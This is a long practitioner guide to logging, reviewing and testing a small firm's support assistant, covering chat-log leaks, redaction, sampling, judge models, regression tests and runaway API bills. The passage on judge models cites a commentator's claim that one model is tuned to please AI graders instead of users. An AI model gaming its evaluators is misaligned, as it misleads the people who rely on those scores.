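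Harry alerted Codeway on 20 January 2026, and the company reportedly fixed the fault across all its apps within hours. Hackread's *Firebase Misconfiguration Exposes 300M Messages From Chat & Ask AI Users* reports that the database may have been open for a long time before that, and that it is difficult to tell whether anyone else copied it before the fix.

The counts vary between reports, but all are in the hundreds of millions. heise's *Millionfold data leaks at AI apps* gives 406 million records from over 18 million users, and TechRadar's *Welcome to the 'AI slop' security crisis* gives 380 million messages from the same number of users. Both took their figures from Firehound, a public directory of leaking apps that is connected with Harry's work. The reports do not explain the difference.

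They also describe the fault differently. Codeway kept the data in Firebase, a Google service that stores data for apps. Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026) describes a common Firebase mistake in which the access rules let anyone read the data without logging in. 404 Media describes a database open to any "authenticated" user, a status anyone could obtain. A developer who tested the second kind of database without logging in would be refused access and wrongly conclude that it was private.

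Chat & Ask AI probably kept all this text so that users could return to their conversations, not for monitoring. The case therefore shows the danger of holding conversations in general. A company running a support assistant has less reason to take that risk, because customers seldom reopen old chats. If Codeway had deleted messages after 90 days, the same mistake would have exposed only the last 90 days of messages.

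### How many apps have the same fault

The OECD's *AI Apps on Apple App Store Leak Data of Millions of Users* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, repeats the claim that 196 of 198 apps leaked data without explaining how the apps were chosen. The 198 were all the apps listed in Firehound at the time. 9to5Mac's *Firehound is a huge repository of App Store apps exposing data* quotes a description of all of them as apps that leak information, so a high proportion of leaks would be expected. heise notes that the criteria for checking an app were unclear.

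More usefully, Malwarebytes and Hackread both report that Harry scanned 200 iPhone apps and found the fault in 103. But neither explains how Harry picked the 200, so "about half" may not apply to AI apps in general.

Larger scans found lower rates. For *1.4 Billion user records exposed by insecure Firebase instances*, MrBruh downloaded 1.5 million of the most popular Android apps, extracted about 800,000 sets of Firebase settings and tested each one. The security company UpGuard ran a similar scan of Supabase, a rival service, and could read 16,326 databases without credentials, as Loupia (2026) reports in *Plus de 16 000 bases de données Supabase exposent des données personnelles*. Abbi Labs, a vendor, reports in *Security monitoring for AI-built apps* that UpGuard checked about 300,000 websites.

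The German security company Crissy Field examined projects made with Lovable, a tool that builds apps from plain-English descriptions. Of 34,545 projects that used Supabase, 24,664 sent database records to a visitor who had not logged in, according to KIberblick's *Lovable-Apps* (2026). Many of these records may be harmless, such as a shop's product listings. But a classifier flagged about 4,000 of the projects as exposing sensitive data, including passport scans and private messages, according to Ganglani's *Lovable AI Data Leak* (2026).

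| Scan | Checked | Found open | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harry, iPhone apps | 200 | 103 | 51.5% |
| Crissy Field, Lovable projects using Supabase | 34,545 | About 4,000 with sensitive data | About 12% |
| UpGuard, websites using Supabase | About 300,000 | 16,326 | About 5% |
| MrBruh, Android apps with Firebase settings | About 800,000 | 11,126 | 1.4% |

These shares are not comparable. Many of the Android apps used Firebase only for analytics and had no user data there to expose, which lowers the last figure. MrBruh and UpGuard also tested only for a collection named "users", so they would have missed an open collection called "conversations". None of the scans singled out customer-support assistants. The example firm cannot use these results to estimate how likely it is to make this mistake, but they show that thousands of developers have made it, which is enough to make it foreseeable.

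Conversations can also leak through open storage folders and website scripts. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) reports that 302.ai, an AI service, left a storage folder open with more than 144,000 chat logs in it, including support logs about sex dolls. Even a shop's support desk can hold conversations that customers would hate to see published. Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026), in *Penny for Your Prompts*, tested the websites of 42 chatbots and found that nine sent users' exact words to outside tracking companies and 21 sent conversation titles. The sites sent this data through ordinary analytics, advertising and session-recording scripts, of the kind many firms put on every page. If a firm has such scripts on its chat page, tracking companies may hold a second log that the firm doesn't know about and cannot delete.

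### Keeping less and protecting the rest

A small team can reduce both the chance of a leak and the amount that a leak would expose.

Questions, replies and tool arguments go in one store, and metadata (times, identifiers, versions, filter decisions and costs) goes in another. The conversation identifier connects the two. Tool arguments belong with the text because they often contain addresses or order numbers. Keeping the stores separate lets staff investigate most technical problems without opening a conversation. The firm can also give each store its own access rules and deletion dates, though the separation achieves very little if both share one password.

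Software can redact email addresses, phone numbers and card numbers by replacing them with labels before it writes a log entry. Redacting later is worse because the original text may already be in a backup or an error report. The software has to redact replies and tool results as well as questions, since an assistant often repeats what a customer typed.

Redaction software misses a lot. It works best on details with a regular format, so it may miss an unusual name or a phone number written in words. If 100 of the example firm's 500 daily conversations contained a phone number and the software caught 95 percent of them, five a day would remain in the logs, or 450 over 90 days. A customer may also be identifiable from circumstances, such as being the only dentist in a village. Some text is sensitive even when it doesn't identify anyone. The questions about suicide that 404 Media saw contained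 no name or number to remove, but one identifying detail elsewhere in the same history could reveal who had asked them. Redacting too much is also a problem, because an entry without its dates and amounts may be useless for settling a complaint.

Replacing text with a hash has a similar weakness. Anyone can compute the hash of a likely phone number or a common question and look for a match, so hashing short, predictable text does not hide it.

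The firm should keep conversation text for less time than metadata, and base the deletion date for text on how long complaints take to arrive. The customer in the kettle case complained 49 days after the conversation, so a 30-day limit would have deleted the text before the complaint, while a 90-day limit would have preserved it. At 500 conversations a day, the firm would hold 45,000 conversations under a 90-day limit, compared with 547,500 if it deleted nothing for three years.

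Keeping metadata for a year is reasonable, since it takes up little space and lets the firm compare versions of the product. But metadata can be sensitive, because a record that a customer kept opening a page about debt reveals something about that customer. The firm can keep the text of any conversation involved in a complaint until it settles the complaint. Some deployers must also keep logs for a legal minimum period, such as the six months the European Union requires for high-risk systems.

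Deletion has to be automatic, because staff in a busy firm are likely to forget it. It also has to cover backups, exported spreadsheets and any copies held by a logging vendor. Once a month, someone can check that deletion is working by looking up the oldest conversation in the store, which takes a minute.

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang include insiders with access to logs among their types of attacker, and recommend separating duties so that no single person controls everything. A team of three cannot do that properly, but it can give each person their own login, limit access to the text store to the one or two who read conversations, and have the database record who opens it.

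Keys that give access to the log store also need protection. Oversecured's *That AI You Confide in May Be an Open Book* (2026) describes a chatbot app whose published code contained its OpenAI key and a private key to its developer's billing system. All the faults found in that audit were in the wrapper apps, not at the model providers. Oversecured sells security scanning, and outsiders can't check its findings because it does not name the apps. Even so, a firm should take the simple precaution of keeping any key with access to logs on its own server and never putting one in a web page or an app.

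**A test that the store is not public.** Someone at the firm should try to read the log as an outsider, in three ways:

1. Open the store's web address in a browser that is not logged in to anything.
2. Create a new customer account and use it to request another customer's conversation.
3. Repeat the request with the key that the firm's own web page sends to every visitor's browser.

All three attempts should fail, and the second matters most for a fault like the one 404 Media describes. The firm should repeat the test whenever it changes the database or its access rules.

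MrBruh's free checker automates part of this for Firebase. It registers a dummy account and requests a count of the entries in the "users" collection. A firm that stores its log under another name could pass this check while exposing every conversation, so it should also run the three attempts by hand on the log itself.

Deployers can't rely on warnings from the storage company or from strangers to keep a database private. MrBruh found that Firebase's control panel warned about a database open to everyone but not about one open to any logged-in user. Google replied that access is private by default, that it sends weekly emails about both settings, and that every customer with such a setting chose it on purpose. MrBruh's own warning emails reached 8,270 addresses, but a month later developers had fixed only 228 of the 11,126 databases. Supabase has since made new tables private by default,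 according to Abbi Labs, but older tables keep the access they had.

A planted secret can reveal some leaks that the test misses. *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) describes how the security researcher HD Moore put unique fake passwords and web addresses into prompts, sent each to a single AI provider and waited to see which ones somebody used. A small firm could place one fake conversation in its text store, containing a web address that appears nowhere else. A visit to that address would mean some person or program had read the store. The absence of visits would not prove that nobody had read it, since a thief might copy the data and never follow the link.

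### Standards and free tools

None of this requires special software. At 500 conversations a day, two ordinary database tables are enough, and a developer can fill them by adding code where the product already calls the model.

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardizes how software records its own activity. Its conventions for generative AI include standard names for details such as the model, the tool calls and the amount of text processed. A firm that uses them does not have to invent its own names and can change logging tools more easily later. The conventions do not cover how long to keep a conversation or who may read it.

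A free logging tool is worth installing if it fills in most of the minimum record automatically and lets the firm delete text on a schedule. The firm should check whether the tool stores full conversations by default and whether it sends them to another company. Running the tool on the firm's own server avoids handing the text to a vendor, but then the firm has to secure the server. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that researchers found 36,769 AI services exposed on the open internet, and only 2 percent of them required a login. The researchers were looking for exposed services, so the figure does not describe self-hosted tools in general. A firm that hosts its own tool should still require a login before it logs any real conversations.

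## Reading conversations and repeating fixed tests

Most silent failures go unnoticed until someone reads the log. In a *sample review*, a person reads a chosen set of real conversations on a schedule, which can reveal faults nobody thought to look for. A *fixed test set* is a saved list of inputs with known acceptable answers. The deployer reruns it after every change to see whether old faults have come back.

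### From a sample to a repair

Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who have taught more than 5,000 engineers and product managers to evaluate AI products, call this kind of reading *error analysis*. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals*, adapt the procedure from qualitative research. For the example firm, it would go like this:

1. Draw 50 of the week's 3,500 conversations at random.
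2. Read each one in full, along with the pages the assistant retrieved and the tools it used.
3. Write a short note, in ordinary words, on each fault.
4. Put similar notes into groups.
5. Count the notes in each group.
6. Fix the largest group.
7. Add that group's conversations to the fixed test set.

Reading 50 conversations at two minutes each takes 100 minutes, which leaves 20 minutes for grouping and counting. The firm has to make repairs during its ordinary development time.

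When a conversation goes wrong in several places, Husain and Shankar suggest starting with the first fault, since it may have caused the others. *Error analysis to find failure modes* (2025) gives the same advice and tells readers not to look for causes yet. The notes should also cover faults that have nothing to do with the model. Husain and Shankar's *AI Evals* describes an assistant that says an order has shipped but omits the tracking link, which the customer needs even if the model has no way to fetch it.

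Suppose the example firm reads 200 conversations over four weeks and ends up with these groups:

| Fault | Conversations |
|---|---|
| Asked for an order number the customer had already given | 9 |
| Quoted last year's delivery price | 6 |
| Said an order had shipped but gave no tracking link | 4 |
| Gave one customer's address to another | 1 |

The firm should fix the address first, even though the order-number fault is the most common, and probably the delivery price next, because that error costs customers money. Counts are useful for choosing between faults that do about the same harm. The firm can then use the log to find the cause of each fault, which might be the prompt for the order numbers and an old help page for the price.

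Husain and Shankar argue for reading first mainly because people don't know what they want from an assistant until they have seen it work. A firm might write a rule that the assistant must pass certain refunds to a person, and discover only by reading that customers find the handover maddening. Someone checking conversations against the written rule would mark them all as correct. In *Automating Error Analysis*, Husain (2026) says it is a common mistake to write the criteria before looking at any data. For the same reason, Husain and Shankar distrust ready-made scores for qualities such as "helpfulness" or "coherence", which can be high while the assistant gets the firm's own policies wrong.

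They also advise against using a language model for the first reading. A model might classify complaints about "lag" as general performance problems, and the firm would miss that customers keep complaining about slow replies. They recommend that a person annotate at least 30 conversations before software suggests any faults. That person should review about 100 in all, or more if new kinds of fault are still appearing.

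All this advice comes from experience. Husain and Shankar sell a course on the subject, call their own answers "sharp opinions", and offer no comparison with teams that worked differently. Wu's one-person study is consistent with their advice, but it also has limits.

Husain and Shankar suggest regularly reading at least 100 new conversations every two to four weeks, and 10 to 20 a week in between. That averages 33 to 60 a week, so the example firm's 50 falls within that range. Reading 50 every week suits the firm better than occasional batches of 100, which would take more than three hours each.

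They also think most small and medium-sized companies should let one person who knows the subject decide what counts as a fault. In the example firm, that is whoever knows the current prices and refund rules. Readers often disagree about faults. *Product Evals in Three Simple Steps*, a practitioner's guide, describes agreement between human reviewers as low as 0.2 to 0.3 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Using a single reader avoids these disagreements, but that reader can be consistently wrong, so it is worth having a colleague mark the same ten conversations now and then.

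### What 50 conversations can show

If a fault affects a share *p* of conversations, any one conversation drawn at random is free of it with probability 1 − *p*. The chance that all *n* conversations in a sample are free of it is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of seeing the fault at least once is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

For the example firm, with 50 conversations a week, this gives:

| Fault rate | Cases in a week | Chance that the sample includes one | Average wait for the first one |
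|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 175 | 92% | About 1 week |
| 1% | 35 | 39% | 2 to 3 weeks |
| 0.1% | 3 or 4 | 5% | About 20 weeks |

Sample review therefore finds common faults well but rare ones poorly. If a fault occurs at a rate of 0.1 percent, about 70 customers would typically encounter it before the person reading the sample did. A deployer may be able to tolerate that if the fault is a clumsy greeting, but not if it is a wrong dose of medicine.

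Even when a week's sample contains no faults, many of the conversations outside it may. The highest plausible fault rate is the value of *p* at which a sample of *n* conversations would be clean only one time in 20, so (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. For small *p*, the solution is close to 3/*n*. With 50 clean conversations, the firm can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 6 percent, but 6 percent would be 210 bad conversations a week. Four clean weeks lower the limit to 1.5 percent, provided that the product and the questions customers ask stayed much the same.

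In the kettle complaint from the last section, an expired help page reached 140 of about 31,500 conversations in nine weeks, or 0.44 percent. If the assistant repeated the 60-day promise in all 140, a random sample of 50 conversations each week would have had a 20 percent chance of including at least one. Over nine weeks, the chance rises to 87 percent. So weekly reading would probably have found the error before the customer complained, after about five weeks on average.

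These figures assume that the reader recognizes a fault on sight. *Product Evals in Three Simple Steps* warns that tired reviewers can miss as many as half of the defects after looking at hundreds of samples. Reading fifty conversations is less tiring, but a reader who missed half of the faults would have a 22 percent chance, instead of 39 percent, of noticing a fault that affects 1 percent of conversations in a given week. Someone who doesn't know that the refund period is 30 days would miss the kettle error every time.

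### Choosing conversations on purpose

A firm can find more faults in the same time through *targeted sampling*, which means reading conversations that are more likely to contain them. It might pick those that led to a complaint, ran unusually long, ended abruptly or touched on refunds or health.

Suppose 175 of the example firm's 3,500 weekly conversations are about refunds. The expired page affected about 16 conversations a week, or roughly 9 percent of this group. If the reader draws 20 refund conversations at random, the chance of including an affected one is 84 percent, compared with 20 percent for 50 drawn from all conversations.

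Some of these signals are more useful than others. The kettle conversation had one short question and one short, confident answer, so neither its length nor its ending would have stood out. An abandoned chat is ambiguous because customers also leave when they have what they need. Complaints are reliable but can come late, and the one about the kettle came after seven weeks. I expect topic to be the best signal for finding wrong facts, and a firm can choose topics by how much harm a mistake would do, without predicting where mistakes will happen.

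A targeted sample doesn't show how common a fault is overall. If the firm found errors in 9 percent of its refund conversations and took that as the rate for the whole product, its estimate would be 20 times too high. The firm can correct for this if it knows what share of all conversations the group makes up. Refund conversations are 5 percent of the total, so this fault occurs in about 0.45 percent of all conversations (5 percent of 9 percent). The firm can't make this correction for conversations that someone picked because they looked interesting.

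Targeting also favors the faults a firm already suspects. Husain and Shankar therefore recommend keeping some random conversations in every batch. The example firm could read 30 targeted conversations and 20 random ones. Even if all 20 random conversations were clean, the overall fault rate could still be as high as about 15 percent, so the firm would need to combine several weeks of random samples before quoting a rate.

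### Judge models

A *judge model* is a language model that grades another model's outputs. It can read all 3,500 conversations, which no one at the example firm can do. Its *sensitivity* is the share of faulty conversations it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of good conversations it passes.

Suppose that 1 percent of the firm's conversations are faulty, and that the judge has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 95 percent. In one week it would produce these results:

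| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 32 | 3 | 35 |
| Good | 173 | 3,292 | 3,465 |
| Total | 205 | 3,295 | 3,500 |

Only about 15 percent of the flags point to faulty conversations, even though the judge is correct about 95 percent of the time. Good conversations outnumber faulty ones by 99 to one, so a small error rate among the good ones produces most of the flags. Checking all 205 flags would take almost seven hours.

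The judge is still useful for choosing which conversations to read. Fifty flagged conversations would contain about eight faulty ones, while a weekly sample of 50 random conversations would contain one every two weeks. But a firm that used the number of flags to estimate how many of its conversations were faulty would get 5.9 percent, almost six times the true rate.

A formula can correct the chart. The flagged share is made up of faulty conversations that the judge caught and good ones that it flagged by mistake:

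flagged share = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For the example firm, that is (0.0586 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0086 / 0.85, or about 1 percent. Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* treats it as one of the two main ways to correct a judge.

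When faults are rare, a small error in the specificity estimate changes the corrected fault rate a lot. If the firm took specificity to be 96 percent instead of 95, the formula would give a fault rate of 2.2 percent. At 94 percent it would give a rate slightly below zero, which is impossible. A firm that measured specificity on 100 good conversations could easily be off by four percentage points. Getting within half a point would take about 7,300 conversations that a person had already marked as good, or about 240 hours of reading.

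The same one-point mistakes matter much less when faults are common. If 20 percent of conversations were faulty, the mistakes would move the formula's answer only to 19 or 21 percent.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that most corrections assume the judge's error rates are known exactly, when in practice they are only estimates, and provides a way to include that uncertainty in the result. (The paper uses "sensitivity" for accuracy on correct answers, the reverse of the usage here.) *Why LLMs Can Actually Judge Other LLMs*, a blog post, describes a method that a small firm could run on a laptop. The software draws thousands of random resamples from the human-labeled conversations, recalculates the judge's error rates and the corrected result each time, and reports the range that covers 95 percent of the results. If that range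 runs from zero to 5 percent, the firm needs more labels.

The other main approach, prediction-powered inference, corrects the judge's figure by the average gap between the judge's labels and a person's. If the judge flags 6 percent of a random sample and a person finds faults in 1 percent of it, the firm subtracts 5 percentage points from the judge's figure for all conversations. A firm that reads random conversations every week already has the person's labels, but a small sample makes the gap uncertain too.

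### How well judges agree with people

The 90 percent sensitivity in the example is high for an untuned judge. In *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, AICET, a center at the National University of Singapore, tested 14 models as judges of feedback that other models had written. The judges recognized valid feedback more than 96 percent of the time but caught less than 25 percent of the invalid or invented feedback. With a sensitivity of 25 percent and a specificity of 96 percent, a judge at the example firm would catch nine of the week's 35 faulty conversations and raise 139 false flags.

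Those figures also show why percent agreement is a poor measure of a judge. This judge would agree with a careful human reader on about 95 percent of conversations, but one that passed every conversation, and so caught no problems, would agree on 99 percent.

Shankar describes the same tendency in *How to Master AI Evals*, a 2025 interview. In class demonstrations, Shankar and Husain paste a conversation into ChatGPT and ask it whether the assistant was correct. ChatGPT answers yes and misses the faults.

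Husain and Shankar advise building a separate judge for each kind of fault, having it return a pass or a fail, and comparing its results with a person's. A narrow question such as "Did the assistant hand over to a person when the policy required it?" is easier to answer consistently than "Was this a good conversation?" Husain and Shankar report that repeated adjustment usually brings such a judge into line with human labels, but give no figures for how closely.

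Getting enough labels is the obstacle for a small deployer. *How many examples do I need for an eval?* (Husain and Shankar, 2026) recommends 100 to 200 labeled examples for each kind of fault. It sets aside 40 to 45 percent of these for adjusting the judge and the same share for a final test, ideally with 30 to 50 failures in each part, or at least 60 in total. If a fault affects 1 percent of conversations, the example firm would have to read about 6,000 random conversations to find 60 failures, which would take more than two years at its usual pace. Targeted sampling and some invented examples would reduce the reading, but building a judge for a rare fault would still be a big project for three people.

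Often a few lines of ordinary code will do instead. The example firm could flag every reply that mentions a refund and a number of days other than 30. This rule would have caught the kettle reply on the first day, at almost no cost and without labels. It would miss "two months" and flag some harmless replies, but the firm could see exactly why it made each mistake. Husain and Shankar recommend trying simple checks like this first and saving judges for faults that persist after the obvious fixes.

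A judge given only the conversation and the retrieved page might well have missed the kettle error, because the reply matched the page. To catch the mistake, the judge needed the current refund policy from another source. Naveed and colleagues note in their 2025 review that the correct answer is often unavailable while a system is running.

Changing the assistant's model can also make an old judge less reliable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, argues that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is bad at working out what users want but very good at producing what an AI grader will like. If this one commentator's assessment is right, a judge that was reliable on the old model's replies could overrate the new one's, and the firm's scores would rise as its service got worse. The safest response is to compare the judge with a person again after every change of model.

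Human readers make mistakes too, so a judge can be useful without being perfect. *Product Evals in Three Simple Steps* argues that the main advantage is scale, since a well-calibrated judge can apply the same standard to hundreds of samples in minutes. Rao and colleagues list how to balance automated and human-checked monitoring as an open question. For the example firm, the arithmetic favors reading conversations first, then adding simple code checks, and using a judge only for a common fault that neither can handle.

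### Building a fixed test set

Each case in a fixed test set needs an input and a way to tell whether the answer is acceptable. The kettle complaint would become the question "How long do I have to return a kettle?", and an acceptable answer would give 30 days and no other period. The firm should send the question through the whole product, including the prompt and the document search, because testing the model alone would not reveal that the search had returned an expired page.

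Husain and Shankar suggest that the test set include every important task and every confirmed fault, and say that such sets often grow to 100 cases or more. The example firm could start with 20 cases and add the faults it finds each week. It should include a few different wordings of the important questions, so that nobody adjusts the prompt to suit one wording.

Because the assistant's answers vary, the most important cases need more than one run. If the assistant gets a question wrong 20 percent of the time, one run has a 20 percent chance of revealing the error, and five runs raise that to 67 percent. At the example firm's cost of $0.004 a reply, running 100 one-question cases five times costs $2. Software can check most of the answers, and a person can review the rest.

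It makes sense to rerun the set after any change to the prompt, documents, tools or model, and to run it automatically every week to catch faults on the provider's side. The firm should look at which cases have started to fail, since the overall score can hide them. A small drop, from 96 passes to 95, may mean that the refund question now fails.

A perfect score does not mean that customers are getting good answers. The 3/*n* rule doesn't apply, because the firm chose the cases instead of drawing them at random from real conversations. Like Wu's tests, these tests also cover only what someone thought to include.

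The test set also goes out of date. If the example firm extends its refund period to 45 days, the correct reply will fail the old test until someone updates the test. A small deployer mostly wants to know whether an old fault has returned, so it should keep the cheap tests for serious faults even if they pass for years. Husain and Shankar suggest running a test less often, or retiring it, once everything passes, and say that a 70 percent pass rate may be more informative than 100 percent. That is good advice for a team trying to improve its product with expensive judges.

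Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, updated its test of factual knowledge in October. It removed questions that had become too easy or were already public, added new ones, and rewrote those that were ambiguous or wrong. Most models then scored lower, although none had become worse. A small firm that edits its tests should therefore run the old and new versions of its product on the same questions before comparing them.

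### Why a new model calls for a rerun

Replacing the model changes every answer at once, and a model that is better overall can be worse at something a support assistant depends on, such as admitting that it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* measures this with factual questions on subjects such as business, health and law. Its "hallucination rate" shows how often a model guesses when it fails to give the right answer. The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals.

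The October figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and the November ones from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026):

| Model | Company | Published | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | November 2026 | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | November 2026 | 55% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | October 2026 | 50% |
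| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | October 2026 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | October 2026 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | October 2026 | 4% |

A deployer that moved from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra would pay 20 percent less for a model that scored five points higher on Artificial Analysis' overall index but guessed more often. The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on a test of questions about computer code, because it was more likely to leave out key facts. If a support assistant left out the conditions of a refund, its answer could mislead customers even if every sentence in it was true.

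Upgrades can also help a great deal. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a fall from 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra. A deployer can't assume the next version will be more or less cautious.

The guessing rate leaves out correct answers, so a rate of 59 percent does not mean that 59 percent of a model's answers are wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58 percent of the questions correctly and guessed on 11 percent of the rest, so it was wrong on about 5 percent of all questions. Argon was wrong on about 2 percent but answered fewer correctly. A firm choosing between them would have to decide whether Carbon's additional correct answers justify its additional errors.

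The rates also depend heavily on the test. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI first listed a hallucination rate of 4.2 percent for GPT-6 Astra on its launch page and then changed it to 2 percent, while Artificial Analysis put the same model at about 50 percent. The companies were evidently measuring different things. None of these figures measures how often the model would invent a refund policy when given the example firm's help pages.

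The firm can measure that itself by adding 20 questions that its help pages don't answer, such as whether it repairs kettles bought elsewhere. The assistant passes if it says it doesn't know or refers the customer to a person. Husain and Shankar recommend a similar number that the assistant should be able to answer, since an assistant that refused everything would otherwise get full marks. Twenty questions are enough to reveal a large change. If the old model guessed on two and the new one on ten, the firm should not switch until it has fixed the problem. A change from ten to twelve could easily be due to chance.

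The fixed tests only check for faults that the firm already knows about, so a new model can pass them and still have others. Husain and Shankar suggest spending 30 minutes reviewing 20 to 50 outputs after any significant change. The example firm can use that week's sample for this. If it releases the new model to a few customers first, it can read their conversations before releasing it to everyone else.

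## Automatic alerts and hard limits

People read conversations and fix tests during working hours, but faults and theft can also happen overnight. Software can check a number every few minutes, day and night, such as the amount the firm has spent in the past hour, and alert a person or stop the system when that number crosses a threshold.

### Anomalies and failures

An *anomaly* is a departure from the normal level of some measurement, called the baseline. In *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls*, Nambi (2026) announced alerts that detect anomalies in a project's daily costs. The software models past daily costs, including seasonal patterns, and warns the customer when a day's costs depart from them.

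An anomaly is not always a failure. If a newspaper recommends the example firm's kettles and the assistant handles 2,000 conversations in a day instead of the usual 500, costs quadruple even though nothing is wrong.

A failure may not show up as an anomaly. Yue (2026), in *I spent $200 a month to SEO-poison Google search results*, describes a demonstration website where Google's Gemini model generated every page anew for each visitor. Google's search crawler kept following the generated links to more generated pages, at a cost of about $20 a day. Yue found out from a $600 charge on a card statement. After a few weeks, the crawler's traffic had become the baseline, so a typical day's total would have looked normal. Counting requests by visitor would have exposed the problem, because they all came from one address.

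If an assistant has wrongly promised 60-day refunds since launch, that error likewise becomes part of the baseline. Today's replies match last month's, so an alert that looks for changes won't catch it. If someone then corrects the help page, the replies will change, and the first alarm may come when the assistant starts giving the right answer.

### Alerts and hard limits

An *alert* is an automatic message to a person when a measured value crosses a threshold. A *hard limit* is a ceiling that stops the system without anyone having to act. OpenAI's *Spend limits* explains that traffic continues after a spend alert, but requests fail after a hard limit is reached.

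A "budget" can be either an alert or a hard limit. Google Cloud offers budgets that only send messages and budgets that stop a service, but customers have to select the kind that stops it. In spring 2026, users in the forum thread *Per project and per organization spending limits buttons missing* concluded that OpenAI's budget settings at the time only sent alerts. A firm that set up an OpenAI budget at that time should check whether it now stops usage.

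An alert is useful only if someone can act on it before most of the damage is done. The provider has to calculate the cost, then someone has to see the alert, find the cause and turn it off. A hard limit doesn't have to wait for a person, but it still depends on how quickly the provider calculates the cost.

### The €54,000 bill

In *Unexpected €54k billing spike in 13 hours*, a developer who posts as zanbezi described a project that had used Google's Firebase only to log users in. The team then added a small text-writing feature and turned on access to Gemini. The project's key was in the code that every visitor's browser downloads, and nothing restricted what the key could do. Shortly afterwards, automated requests unrelated to the team's users began arriving overnight.

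The team had a budget alert set at €80 and a cost anomaly alert. Both alerts came a few hours late, and costs had reached about €28,000 by the time they reacted. The team disabled the service and replaced its keys, which stopped the traffic. The bill then rose to more than €54,000 as delayed cost reports came in. Google's support staff classified the charges as valid usage and refused to adjust them.

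If the €54,000 was spent evenly over 13 hours, spending rose by about €69 a minute and passed the €80 threshold in about 70 seconds. A €10 threshold would have been crossed only about a minute sooner, and the delay was hours long, so the threshold was not the problem.

A stolen API key can lead to a bill that threatens the survival of a very small company. Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* describes three developers in Mexico who normally paid about $180 a month. Someone used their key on 11 and 12 February 2026 and ran up $82,314.44 in charges, about 457 times the usual bill. Google replied that customers are responsible for securing their own keys. The developers feared that paying even a third of the bill could make them insolvent, and argued that the platform should halt or verify charges at abnormal levels. Even a hard limit of ten times the usual bill,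 $1,800, would have prevented most of the loss.

Some attacks end before any alert could help. Lúcio, who runs the website of a family tire shop in Brazil, reconstructed one in *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini* (2026). It began at 15:00 UTC on 10 June, made 515,226 calls in the first hour, and was over by 17:00. A warning of suspicious activity came two hours after the attack, and billing data took about ten hours. Charges and pending charges came to about $14,000, for a business that usually paid $44 a month. In *$13,946 in unauthorized Gemini API charges* (2026), a Polish taxi-dispatch company reports a similar attack that started at 3:05 a.m. Polish time and made more than a million requests in 90 minutes.

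The tire shop's records suggest that the number of requests is a better signal than cost. The attacker tried the key once a day on 8 and 9 June, then made 104 test calls three hours before the attack. Those calls cost too little to trigger a spending alert. But the shop normally made almost no Gemini calls, so an alert on the number of requests could have gone off in time to disable the key.

These cases share a cause that other firms can check for. Google had long told customers that keys for services such as Maps were safe to publish on a website. When a project later gained access to Gemini, its old unrestricted keys gained access too. Techzine reports that the security company Truffle Security found 2,863 active public keys that worked for Gemini. Model access can also be stolen without these keys, and the losses can be far larger. *LLMjacking* (David, 2026) reports that Google's threat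 researchers know of victims who were charged more than $100,000 in a single day.

### What Google changed

Google introduced several controls during 2026:

- Monthly caps that Google sets for each billing account. Google's *Billing* lists $250 for new paying customers, then $2,000, then $20,000 to $100,000.
- Monthly caps that customers can set for each project.
- Prepaid credit, which Google began to require of many new customers in March.
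- A ban on unrestricted keys for Gemini, from 19 June.
- Spend caps in Google Cloud's general budget tool, from July. Aleinikov (2026), in *Google Cloud Budget Spend Caps*, reports that they had left the preview stage by November and covered six services.

The account caps offer an established customer little protection, because Google raises them automatically. An account moves to the top tier once it has paid $1,000 in total and 30 days have passed since its first payment. At $10 a day, the example firm would reach that tier in its fourth month, and its cap would rise to at least $20,000.

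When a provider raises spending limits automatically, an attacker's spending may trigger the increase. Tom's Hardware describes a customer, Davies, with a $7 budget and an account limited to $2,000. Google upgraded the account without notice. By the time Davies got a budget alert the next morning, card charges had reached A$10,000. Another A$15,000 went through while Davies was talking to Google support. Johnson (2026), in *Google users fight for refunds as unauthorized API usage bills soar*, reports that Google reimbursed two customers featured in the article but kept the policy of raising limits automatically.

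Caps that customers set are much more useful. Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* reports a delay of about ten minutes before a cap takes effect, and the customer pays for any usage in that time. At the average pace of the €54,000 case, ten minutes would cost about €690, so a project cap of €100 would have reduced the bill to roughly €800. The attack on the taxi company ran at $155 a minute, so the same delay would have cost it about $1,550.

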